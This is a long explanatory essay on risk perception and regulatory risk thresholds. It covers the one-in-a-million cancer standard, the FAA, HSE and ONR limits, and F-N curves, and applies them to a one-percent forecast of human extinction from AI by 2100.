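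When people first hear a forecaster's one-percent estimate, they know the risk only from a description, so prospect theory suggests they will give it too much weight. They then go back to daily life, where no such catastrophe happens. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites several studies in which people who had both stated odds and their own experience came to rely on experience and ignore the odds. The alarm that followed a widely shared warning about AI could fade in the same way.

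### Small numbers without comparisons

People also misjudge small probabilities because they have nothing to compare them with. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people about the risk of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that average willingness to pay for insurance did not vary among people who were told the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. In another comparison, it was about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one of the numbers. Most would presumably have known that 1 in 650 was worse than 1 in 68,000 if they had seen both, but each number seemed small on its own.

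Psychologists call this a problem of evaluability, meaning how easily someone can judge a quantity on its own. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge a small probability, especially comparisons with other risks whose likelihood they already have a feel for.

Seeing two probabilities side by side only partly helps people weigh them. Sunstein cites a study of serious road injuries in which people would pay only 20 percent more to reduce their risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction was worth three times as much. People knew which reduction was better but did not increase their payment in proportion.

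One percent is easier to grasp than 1 in 10,000,000, so these results may not fully apply to it. But in everyday life one percent is often trivial, as with a one-percent discount or measurement error. In arguments about AI, it looks tiny beside the much higher p(doom) estimates of some well-known figures, though it would look enormous next to the chance that a particular flight will crash.

### Why extinction may seem unreal

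None of the experiments described so far involved extinction, so any explanation of why a one-percent chance of it feels like zero is partly inference. There are several reasons to think many people would dismiss such a chance.

A one percent chance of human extinction can feel close to zero partly because there is no example to remember. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case where the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. They took the defendant's claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. The researchers propose that unlikely events in general carry more weight when people can easily think of cases. People can think of many plane crashes and floods, but for human extinction they have only fiction and the fate of other species. Gary Marcus complains that AI extinction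 scenarios are not concrete enough. He is questioning whether they are plausible, but scenarios that lack detail are also harder to imagine and so easier to ignore.

People may also fail to imagine how bad an unfamiliar disaster would be. Siegrist and Gutscher (2008), in *Natural Hazards and Motivation for Mitigation Behavior*, compared people who had suffered severe losses in a flood with people who had not, and found that the second group strongly underestimated how bad a flood feels. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so everyone is in the second group's position. A person can imagine dying or losing their family, but it is much harder to imagine the loss of everybody and of everything people would have gone on to do.

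The number of deaths may not make up for this. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish two ways of judging how much something matters. In valuation by calculation, people take account of quantity throughout its range, while in valuation by feeling, they respond to what the thing is and are relatively insensitive to its quantity. Someone who judges disasters by feeling might find eight billion deaths more upsetting than a million, but nowhere near 8,000 times as upsetting.

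Suppose a person's concern doubles each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Eight billion deaths would then cause about 15 times as much concern as one million. If this person multiplied concern by probability, a one-percent chance of extinction would worry them about as much as a 15 percent chance of losing a city of a million people. Yet the expected number of deaths from the extinction risk is more than 500 times as high. Nobody has shown that concern follows this rule, but Coleman and colleagues found that Americans set a lower threshold for extinction after thinking about the death of a single city. This suggests that people don't fully take in the difference in scale unaided, although the exercise didn't change their spending priorities.

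Liking a technology may have a similar effect. Sunstein notes that people who strongly like a product, such as alcohol or cigarettes in some communities, are unlikely to think about its dangers even when these are quite probable. People who enjoy using AI or earn their living from it might likewise prefer not to think about extinction. By the same reasoning, people who already dislike AI might exaggerate the risk.

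People may also react with fear. Extinction would include the death of the listener and everyone they love, a much more emotional prospect than an electric shock. Films and novels have given many people a vivid, if misleading, picture of machines wiping out humanity. In the 2026 polls, most Americans were worried that AI could threaten human survival. People will most likely split as they did in the insurance experiments, with some dismissing a one-percent chance altogether and others reacting as though it were far higher.

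### Seat belts and floods

If people judge a probability by whether it seems small, then the same risk should worry them more when it comes as a larger number. Slovic and colleagues tested this with seat belts, which most American motorists in the 1970s did not wear despite years of publicity campaigns. They estimated that about 1 in every 3.5 million car trips killed someone in the vehicle, counting each person's journey as a separate trip. The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. If every trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of dying in at least one of them is

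1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.011,

or about one percent. By the same method, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disabling injury on each trip becomes a chance of about 33 percent over 50 years.

They then ran a small study with 79 people, most of them students. One group read the risks for a single trip, and the other read the risks for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group thought the information would change their use of seat belts. In the lifetime group, 39 percent expected to wear them more. In the single-trip group, 54 percent supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78 percent of the lifetime group.

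The two groups read different arguments as well as different statistics, so the study tested both together. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary" because the risk was so small, while the lifetime group read that wearing them was quite important because the risk was so high. The study also measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they later did.

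The lifetime risk of death that the researchers presented as high was about one percent. People may have responded more to the 33 percent chance of a disabling injury, so the study doesn't show that one percent alone would have alarmed anyone. In the single-trip group, nine in ten did not expect to change their own behaviour, yet more than half supported a law. People can therefore be unwilling to act on a small risk themselves and still want the government to act.

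Chaudhry and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with flood risk, which American officials usually give as a chance per year. A one-percent chance of a flood each year works out to about 0.0027 percent a day, or 26 percent over 30 years, the length of a typical mortgage. Very few people buy flood insurance voluntarily. The US government estimated that only 17 percent of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had any.

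In one experiment, 1,076 people each started with $95. In each of 15 rounds, they could pay 45 cents or take a one-percent chance of losing $45. The researchers chose a few participants at random to play for real money. One group saw the one-percent chance of a loss in a single round, while the other saw the 26 percent chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. In the first round, about 58 percent of the one-percent group paid the 45 cents, compared with about 70 percent of the 26 percent group.

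A second experiment, with 2,076 people, presented the same choice as a decision about flood insurance. Showing the 30-year risk raised the share who bought insurance from about 62 to 77 percent. Among people living in flood-prone areas, the increase was smaller, from 72 to about 78 percent. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher had already found that people perceive more danger from flooding when they are shown the risk over 30 years rather than one (*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, 2006).

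The effect of the longer period did not fade over the rounds, even when participants saw many without a loss. This is some evidence against the idea that experience soon makes people forget the odds, although 15 rounds on a computer are a poor substitute for decades of living beside a river.

In the experiments, more than half of the people who saw only the one-percent figure took it seriously enough to pay to avoid the loss. The price equaled the expected loss, so refusing was not an obvious mistake. In the first experiment, changing 1 percent to 26 percent altered the decisions of only about one person in eight.

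Longer periods have a drawback too. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people respond less to the size of a probability when it covers a very long time. An estimate of extinction risk by 2100 covers more than 70 years, so the risk may feel remote even to people who expect AI to become dangerous much sooner.

Another way to get people's attention is to describe the disaster itself. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests reminding people of cases where things did go wrong, since a strong emotional reaction can stop them from dismissing a risk. But if this works by making people forget about probability, it will work just as well when the risk is one in a billion. It might get someone to act on a one-percent chance of extinction, but it wouldn't help them judge whether one percent is a lot.

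### Three ways to restate one percent

Suppose AI has a one-percent chance of killing everyone between 2026 and 2100. The same chance can sound quite different depending on how someone expresses it.

Spread evenly over 74 years, a one-percent risk is about 1 in 2.7 million a day, slightly more than the risk of dying on a single car trip in the 1970s. Many people would ignore a risk that small, as many motorists did. This daily average also misrepresents when the danger would come. If the risk depends on the arrival of superintelligence, it might be nearly zero in most years and much higher in a few.

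Restating the risk over a longer period, as in the flood example, only works if the risk continues at the same rate. A risk of one percent a year comes to about 52 percent over 74 years, while a risk of one percent for the whole period is still one percent. People who confuse the two will be far too frightened or far too calm.

A speaker could instead say that humanity has a 99 percent chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100. This sounds almost guaranteed, and a listener may hear it as a 99 percent chance that AI will turn out well. But the 99 percent includes every outcome short of extinction, however bad.

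Offering a comparison, as Kunreuther and colleagues recommend, may help more. For someone who would otherwise live to 2100, a one-percent chance of extinction from AI is about the same personal risk as dying in a car during 50 years of travel at 1970s accident rates. This comparison is less exact than it sounds. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, says that 1 in 140 Americans dies in a car accident, but its own figures of 50,000 trips and a risk of 1 in 4 million per trip imply about 1 in 80. Unlike the AI estimate, both figures are at least based on records of real accidents.

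The comparison with driving could also make extinction seem too ordinary. Americans have lived with the danger of cars for generations, and each of them benefits from cars in some way. Car accidents kill people a few at a time and leave others to mourn them, look after their children and build safer roads. The one-percent chance of extinction is a single risk that everyone shares, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to do any of this.

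## Where did the one-in-a-million standard come from, and how is it applied?

For decades, American regulators have treated a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer as too small to worry about. They first used this standard for drug residues in meat, then applied it to pesticides, polluted air and hazardous waste. Agencies have often accepted much larger risks, and the standard has never been a general limit on the risks people may face.

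### The ban on carcinogens in food

In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York. Under the clause, no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Congress extended the ban to colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had thought the clause redundant because its own bill already kept hazardous additives out of food. The Eisenhower administration accepted it anyway, to "allay any lingering apprehension".

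Congress chose a complete ban because nobody knew what dose of a carcinogen was safe. Toxicologists had usually assumed that a poison does no harm below some threshold dose. Crump (2018) explains in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* that by the 1970s scientists had realised that cancer could develop from a mutation in a single cell. A carcinogen therefore probably had no such threshold, which would mean that every dose carries some risk.

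A rule of zero proved hard to apply. Farmers gave cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to make them grow faster. In the 1960s Congress allowed carcinogenic animal drugs as long as inspectors found "no residue" in the food, but what inspectors could find depended on their instruments. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks (2019) recalls that when he joined the FDA as a laboratory scientist, the limit of detection had become the safety standard. If a potent carcinogen was harder to detect than a weak one, the FDA might allow more of the potent one. Better instruments also made the rule stricter, whether or not anyone's health was at stake. The problem became urgent after 1970, when researchers linked DES to vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

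### From one in 100 million to one in a million

An earlier scare had produced a possible solution. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in cranberries, and the health secretary's advice not to buy them nearly ruined the industry. Kelly (1991) reports in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* that the health department then asked the National Cancer Institute what amounts of carcinogens were safe, and that the institute's director asked the statistician Nathan Mantel how many laboratory animals it would take to show that a substance was safe.

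Mantel and a colleague, Ray Bryan, could not answer without first defining "safe". In a 1961 article they assumed, for the sake of discussion, that it meant a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer. Mantel later said of the number, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

In 1973 the FDA proposed using Mantel and Bryan's number for residues of animal drugs. The rule it issued in 1977 used one in a million instead. Accounts of the reason differ. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* attributes the change to public comment, but Kelly found that only two people or organisations had commented, although the FDA's commissioner had asked for views on the risk level. Rodricks credits Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel, who proposed one in a million after long discussions with the agency's scientists.

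The new risk limit was a hundred times higher, but the permitted dose may not have risen by as much. The FDA had also replaced Mantel and Bryan's formula, which could underestimate the risk at very low doses, with a more cautious method.

After a further notice in 1979, the agency published its final rule on 31 December 1987. In it, the FDA (1987) reported a "clear consensus" that risks of about one in a million were insignificant. Some commenters thought that 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in 10,000 might be insignificant too, but there was less agreement about these levels. One in a million was a compromise between safety and practicality, because the FDA also wanted a number high enough to let farmers keep using carcinogenic drugs.

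The FDA defined "no residue" as any concentration below the one-in-a-million level, rather than arguing that the law permits trivial cancer risks. A residue that chemists can detect may therefore legally count as no residue, as the agency explained in 2002. This rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rule defines the permitted concentration as one that gives the test animals a maximum lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The FDA assumes that this means no significant increase in risk for people.

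### Kelly's search for the source

By 1991 agencies were applying the one-in-a-million standard to much more than meat, and Kelly, a toxicologist, tried to find out where it came from. Kelly's team searched databases and telephoned the White House, the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), two former heads of the EPA, Greenpeace and many others. No official at any agency that used the number knew what it was based on. Someone at a federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Another person had assumed that people chose it because "one-in-a-million sounded like such a nice phrase", and another thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning.

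This informal survey showed only that officials had forgotten where the number came from. Kelly eventually traced the number through the FDA's published notices to Mantel and Bryan.

Kelly's more important finding was that the number's meaning had changed. The FDA had intended one in a million as a level below which a risk needed no further attention, and had said it should not be read as the acceptable level of residues in meat. Other agencies later treated it as the most risk anyone should have to accept. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is effectively stationary, then making one mile per hour the highway speed limit.

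*Against the De Minimis Principle* draws the same distinction between risks to ignore and risks to accept. A patient may accept a medicine with a high risk of side effects because the expected benefit is large enough, but that doesn't make the side effects negligible. Likewise, a risk above one in a million may still be acceptable, but somebody has to examine it and give a reason for accepting it.

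Kelly calls the one-in-a-million figure arbitrary and blames it for billions of dollars of needless spending on hazardous waste. Rodricks, who helped introduce it, agrees that science could not supply the number and calls it a policy choice. Any cutoff would have been a policy choice. A different one would change the argument about extinction little, because even if the FDA had chosen 1 in 10,000, a one-percent risk would be a hundred times higher.

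### What the number measures

One in a million is an upper estimate of the extra lifetime chance that a person will develop cancer because of exposure to one substance. According to Kelly, about one American in three develops cancer from all causes, so an added risk of one in a million raises a person's chance from about 33.3333 percent to 33.3334 percent.

Researchers can't observe a risk this small, because an experiment would need millions of animals. In practice they rarely measure risks below about 1 in 10, so they give animals high doses, count the tumours and extrapolate downwards. Under the 1987 rule, the FDA estimates the dose that would give cancer to 1 percent of the animals, takes the upper end of the statistical uncertainty about the risk at that dose, and draws a straight line from there to zero risk at zero dose. The permitted dose is therefore no more than one ten-thousandth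 of the dose expected to cause cancer in 1 percent of the animals.

For doses on the straight line, the calculation is

added lifetime risk = daily dose × slope factor,

where the slope factor is the added risk per unit of daily dose. Suppose that a chemical causes cancer in at most 1 percent of animals that receive 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day for life. Its slope factor is 0.01 divided by 0.1, or 0.1 per milligram per kilogram per day.

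Suppose a town's water contains 0.35 micrograms of this chemical per litre. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day takes in 0.7 micrograms a day, which is 0.00001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Multiplying this by the slope factor gives an added lifetime risk of 0.000001, or one in a million.

If a city of a million people drank this water for 70 years, the usual assumption for a lifetime, the expected number of extra cancers in all that time would be one, beside more than 300,000 from other causes. If all 340 million Americans drank it, there would be about 340 extra cases, or roughly five a year. The number of cases rises in step with the concentration:

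| Chemical in the water (micrograms per litre) | Added lifetime risk for each person | Extra cases in a city of a million over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 35 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,500 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

These are upper estimates, and the true number of cases could be much lower. The FDA once estimated that the sweetener saccharin caused 1,200 cancer deaths a year in the United States, but said the real number was between zero and 1,200.

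### Where agencies accept more

Different agencies and programmes use different numbers. The National Academies' review reports that the World Health Organization used a risk of 1 in 100,000 for its drinking-water guidelines, without indicating how it chose that level. *Extractables and Leachables in Pharmaceutical Products*, a review from January 2026, reports that an international guideline on impurities in medicines uses the same level. Even the FDA decided that allowing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from industrial chemicals called PCBs in fish protected the public adequately, since the contamination was everywhere and fish is a useful source of protein. Kelly cites a millionfold difference between the target risks in the EPA's regulations for arsenic.

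Pesticide law moved towards the stricter end. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. Turner notes that in the accompanying report this meant a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a policy of cutting workers' exposure to carcinogens as close to zero as technology allowed, and on that basis it tightened its limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). According to *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, OSHA could regulate benzene only if it first determined that the chemical posed a significant risk of harm.

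The justices suggested that a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of cancer at work would be significant, but did not fix an exact boundary. The ruling pushed agencies to put numbers on risks. *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals* (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992) quotes former EPA head William Ruckelshaus, who called the result a shotgun wedding between science and the law.

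OSHA has allowed workers to face much higher risks than regulators would allow in food. Under the limits it revised in the 1980s, the remaining lifetime cancer risk was 5 to 16 in 1,000 for benzene, about 8 in 1,000 for arsenic and 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. Some of these risks exceed one percent. OSHA accepted them largely because industry could not feasibly reduce exposure further, not because it described them as insignificant. Regulators also reasoned that workers accept more risk in return for wages. For comparison, in 1984 the average risk of being killed at work over a 45-year career was about 3 in 1,000, and about 8 to 19 in 1,000 in mining and other hazardous occupations.

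The EPA's policy for air pollution grew out of another court case. In 1987 a federal appeals court told the agency to decide first what level of emissions was safe, without considering cost, and only then to add a margin of safety. The EPA responded with a general policy that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, such as someone living beside a factory fence. It would then try to bring the risk below one in a million for as many people as possible. The agency has repeatedly refused to set an absolute limit on anyone's risk.

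In 1990 the EPA adopted a similar range for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. It described risks from one in a million to one in 10,000 as generally acceptable, and made one in a million the "point of departure" for setting each site's target. It could sometimes allow risks above one in 10,000.

The EPA also considered the number of people affected when it decided whether to regulate several sources of benzene in the air (Travis and Hattemer-Frey, 1988). It proposed no new controls on leaking equipment, which caused an estimated 0.3 cancer cases a year nationwide, because the cost greatly exceeded the health benefit. It did propose controls on plants that process by-products of coke, a fuel made from coal. These plants caused an estimated three cases a year, and the most exposed people faced a higher risk.

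### The record of 132 decisions

In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) studied how agencies behave in practice, which policies and court rulings do not reveal. They collected 132 federal decisions about carcinogens and, for each decision, looked up the risk estimate officials had when they decided whether to regulate. They took the estimates at face value because they wanted to know how officials responded to a given number, not whether the number was right.

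Agencies had regulated every chemical that gave the most exposed members of the public a lifetime cancer risk above 4 in 1,000. Except in one FDA decision, they had never acted to reduce a risk below one in a million.

When Travis and colleagues took account of how many cancers a substance would cause in total, they found that agencies were much stricter about exposures that affected the whole US population. For small groups, agencies always acted on risks above about 4 in 1,000 and never on risks below 1 in 10,000. For the whole population, they always acted on risks above about 3 in 10,000 and never on risks below one in a million.

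Between the two boundaries, the decision depended mainly on cost, and agencies regulated only when saving a life cost less than $2 million. Above the upper boundary, they regulated whatever the cost. The finding about cost rests on only 23 chemicals, and most of the decisions date from the early 1980s under the Reagan administration, so the boundaries describe how agencies acted in one period and have no legal force.

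Regulating a risk did not necessarily eliminate it. Travis and Hattemer-Frey looked at 36 carcinogens after regulation and found that about 70 percent still posed a lifetime risk above one in a million to the most exposed people, and about 30 percent posed a risk above one in 10,000. They concluded that requiring every risk to fall below one in a million, whatever the cost, would be unrealistic and inconsistent with past practice.

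### One percent on the same scale

Extinction would kill everyone, so a one-percent chance of it is a one-percent risk to each person. If the forecast covers 2026 to 2100, that is 74 years, close to the 70-year lifetime that regulators assume. A child born in 2026 would then face a risk 10,000 times the level that the FDA treats as insignificant, provided that a forecaster's judgement can be compared with an estimate from animal experiments at all.

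| Lifetime risk to one person | How agencies or courts have used it | One percent is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | FDA counts a drug residue as "no residue" | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | World Health Organization guidelines for drinking water | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | EPA policy for the person most exposed to air pollution | 100 |
| 3 in 10,000 | Agencies always acted when the whole US population was exposed | 33 |
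| 1 in 1,000 | Supreme Court suggested this was significant at work | 10 |
| 4 in 1,000 | Agencies always acted, even for small groups | 2.5 |
| 5 to 16 in 1,000 | Risk left by OSHA's benzene limit in the 1980s | 0.6 to 2 |

Older people face less of the risk because they will not live to 2100. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, someone with 35 years left has about a 0.47 percent chance of dying this way, which is still 4,700 times the FDA's level. If most of the danger comes in the next decade or two, that person faces nearly all of it.

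Extinction would affect everybody, so the most relevant boundary in the record of federal decisions is the one for the whole population, 3 in 10,000. The superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38 percent, more than 12 times that boundary. It was just under 4 in 1,000, the level at which agencies always acted for small groups. Their median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but that covered about eight years rather than a lifetime.

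One in a million is an extremely demanding standard for extinction. To meet it over 70 years, the annual risk could be no more than about 1 in 70 million. Researchers have used the survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year on the extinction risk from natural hazards. Over 70 years, that limit adds up to about 80 in a million, which is too high to show that natural hazards together meet the FDA's standard. An AI extinction risk somewhat above one in a million would not be obviously intolerable.

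A one-percent risk is far above the range in which agencies weighed the cost of protecting the whole population, and in every comparable case on record they tried to reduce the risk. But they often left substantial risks in place, so these cases don't show how far agencies would have to reduce a one-percent risk or whether they should ban its source.

The closest precedents for tolerating a risk of about one percent are OSHA's limits for benzene and a few other chemicals. Those limits applied to workers, who were paid for the work and could in principle quit. Most of the people who would die in an extinction caused by AI have no part in building it and no way to avoid the risk. Limits on cancer risk also concern illnesses that people develop separately, rather than a single disaster that kills everyone.

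## What do safety standards allow when one accident can kill many people?

Cancer limits are an incomplete standard for judging extinction risk because they don't account for how many people could die together. A chemical that gives each person in a city of a million a one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer kills one person on average. A dam with a one-in-a-million chance of bursting and drowning the whole city poses the same risk to each person and causes the same expected number of deaths, but only the dam could kill everyone at once.

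Extinction resembles a dam failure more than exposure to a harmful chemical. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have long dealt with accidents that can kill many people at once, and some limit societal risk as well as individual risk.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, sets stricter limits for worse failures of an airliner's systems. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight-hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. There is no stricter limit for failures that would kill more people, so the limit is the same for an aircraft with 20 seats as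 for one with 500.

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faulty systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight-hours, roughly a tenth of all accidents. The people who devised the standard wanted fewer than one such accident in the same number of hours. They assumed that about 100 types of failure could bring down a typical large aircraft, so they divided the target by 100, which gave one in a billion per flight-hour for each type. The FAA traces its values to the Concorde programme and has kept them because they have worked well in service.

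At the target rate for all systems combined, a passenger on a ten-hour flight has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a system failure. A one-percent chance of death equals the risk of 10,000 such flights.

Hourly rates can make extinction look safer than flying, but the comparison is misleading. A one-percent chance spread evenly from 2026 to 2100 is about 1.5 in 100 million per hour. That is 15 times the FAA's limit for a single type of catastrophic failure, but less than a sixth of the target for all of an aircraft's systems. These rates don't reflect that people spend far less than 74 years in the air, or that an aircraft carries a few hundred people at most.

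The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer also needs convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure will not happen during the entire working life of every aircraft of that type. If a type flies 100 million hours, a failure exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 10 percent chance of ever happening. If experience shows that the failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below that limit is not enough.

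### Limits for people who live nearby

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and regulators seldom ask for more precautions. People will tolerate the risks in between for the sake of jobs, electricity or other benefits, as long as operators keep them as low as reasonably practicable. This means operators must take every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

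HSE's top band begins at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The bottom band covers risks below one in a million a year for both groups. This limit is looser than the one-in-a-million standard for cancer, which covers a whole lifetime, because one in a million a year adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same two boundaries to the risk that people living near a nuclear site will die in an accident there. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) calls these numbers targets, and most of them are not mandatory. Inspectors may consider closing a site that exceeds the upper level, but the site can keep running if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term.

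In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead compared the risk from a reactor with the risks that people already face. Under the NRC's goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer among people nearby. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first goal is equivalent to a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The policy statement was not a regulation, but it influenced later regulatory decisions, and the NRC still cites the cancer goal in its public material.

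A one-percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, gives each person a risk of death of about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, slightly above the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. If the one percent covers ten years, the annual risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public and equal to the limit for workers.

The first comparison is less reassuring than it may seem, because HSE's upper limits are far from normal practice. HSE says they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in British agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, as did about 1 in 21,000 in construction. A one-percent chance of extinction by 2100 would therefore expose everyone, including children, to a higher annual risk than either group of workers faced.

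HSE is also stricter about new developments. It advises planners not to allow most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. A one-percent chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 14 times that risk a year. HSE treats new housing differently because refusing permission costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can be expensive. The same reasoning would favour caution about superintelligence before anyone builds it, although giving it up might mean losing large benefits.

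### Limits on large accidents

All the British and American limits just described would treat the chemical and the dam alike, because they concern one person's chance of dying. ONR therefore also has a target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, whether immediately or years later from radiation. A site should have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing such an accident. Below 1 in 10 million a year, inspectors need not press for improvements. The 1 in 100,000 level reflects a 1990 report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station.

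Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing at least 50 people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this limit on the oil and chemical works on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to the works to be just tolerable.

Both limits apply to a given number of deaths "or more", so an accident that killed everyone would count towards them. This permits a comparison without any extrapolation:

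| Standard | Limit per year | One percent by 2100 is higher by a factor of | One percent within ten years is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: one member of the public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 10 |
| HSE: one member of the public, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 140 | 1,000 |
| NRC: prompt death near a reactor (approximate) | 1 in 2,000,000 | 270 | 2,000 |
| HSE: 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 0.7 | 5 |
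| ONR: 100 or more deaths, upper level | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 100 |
| ONR: 100 or more deaths, lower level | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,400 | 10,000 |

Read literally, HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year would allow a chemical works to run a one-percent risk of killing everyone on Earth by 2100, since that is an annual chance of about 1 in 7,400. HSE cannot have intended this, because the limit is meant for accidents that kill around 50 people.

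Neither regulator enforces these limits rigidly. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, describes a policy of not making operators reduce risks that are purely societal. HSE looks for cheap improvements that operators will make voluntarily and hopes for larger ones when they replace old plant.

The British nuclear limits are also under review. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) called the existing culture overly conservative and recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, decide how much risk is tolerable. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would examine the question. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps both numbers for accidents that kill 100 or more people. It renames the lower one a "regulatory focus level", to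 make clear that it guides where inspectors spend their time and is not a target for operators. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version, but ONR (2026) intends to update its approach to risk once the panel reports.

### How an F-N curve works

Regulators use an F-N curve to cover accidents of every size, because they cannot tell from a limit for 50 deaths what to do about 500 or 5,000. The curve plots the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people.

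A hypothetical chemical plant can have only three kinds of serious accident. The first would kill 10 people and happens about 100 times in a million years, the second would kill 100 people and happens 10 times, and the third would kill 1,000 people and happens once. Each kind has the same expected loss of 1,000 deaths in a million years.

To draw the curve, an analyst adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident. Accidents that kill 1,000 or more people happen once in a million years. Accidents that kill 100 or more happen 11 times in that time, because this count includes the deadliest accident. Accidents that kill 10 or more happen 111 times. The analyst plots these three points on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, so that common small accidents and very rare large ones both fit.

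The regulator then draws a line across the graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it. Many such lines have the form

F = C / N^a,

where C sets how strict the line is overall and a sets how steeply it falls. HSE specifies only one point, 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, then a is 1 and C is 50 divided by 5,000, or 0.01. The Netherlands has used a much steeper line for industrial sites as a guide for planning decisions, with a equal to 2 and C equal to 0.001.

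| Deaths | Plant's frequency of this many deaths or more | Limit on the extended HSE line | Limit on the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 11 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 |

*Frequencies are events per million years.*

The imaginary plant easily meets the British standard at every point but always fails the Dutch one. Its risk is 11 times the Dutch limit for 10 deaths and 1,000 times the limit for 1,000 deaths.

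The gap widens because the Dutch line is steeper. On the British line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which keeps the expected loss the same, while on the Dutch line it must be 100 times rarer. A regulator who chooses the steeper line thinks one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, a guide from a safety consultancy, points out that a steep line also favours designs with less potential for accidents that kill many people, and that the lines regulators use vary widely.

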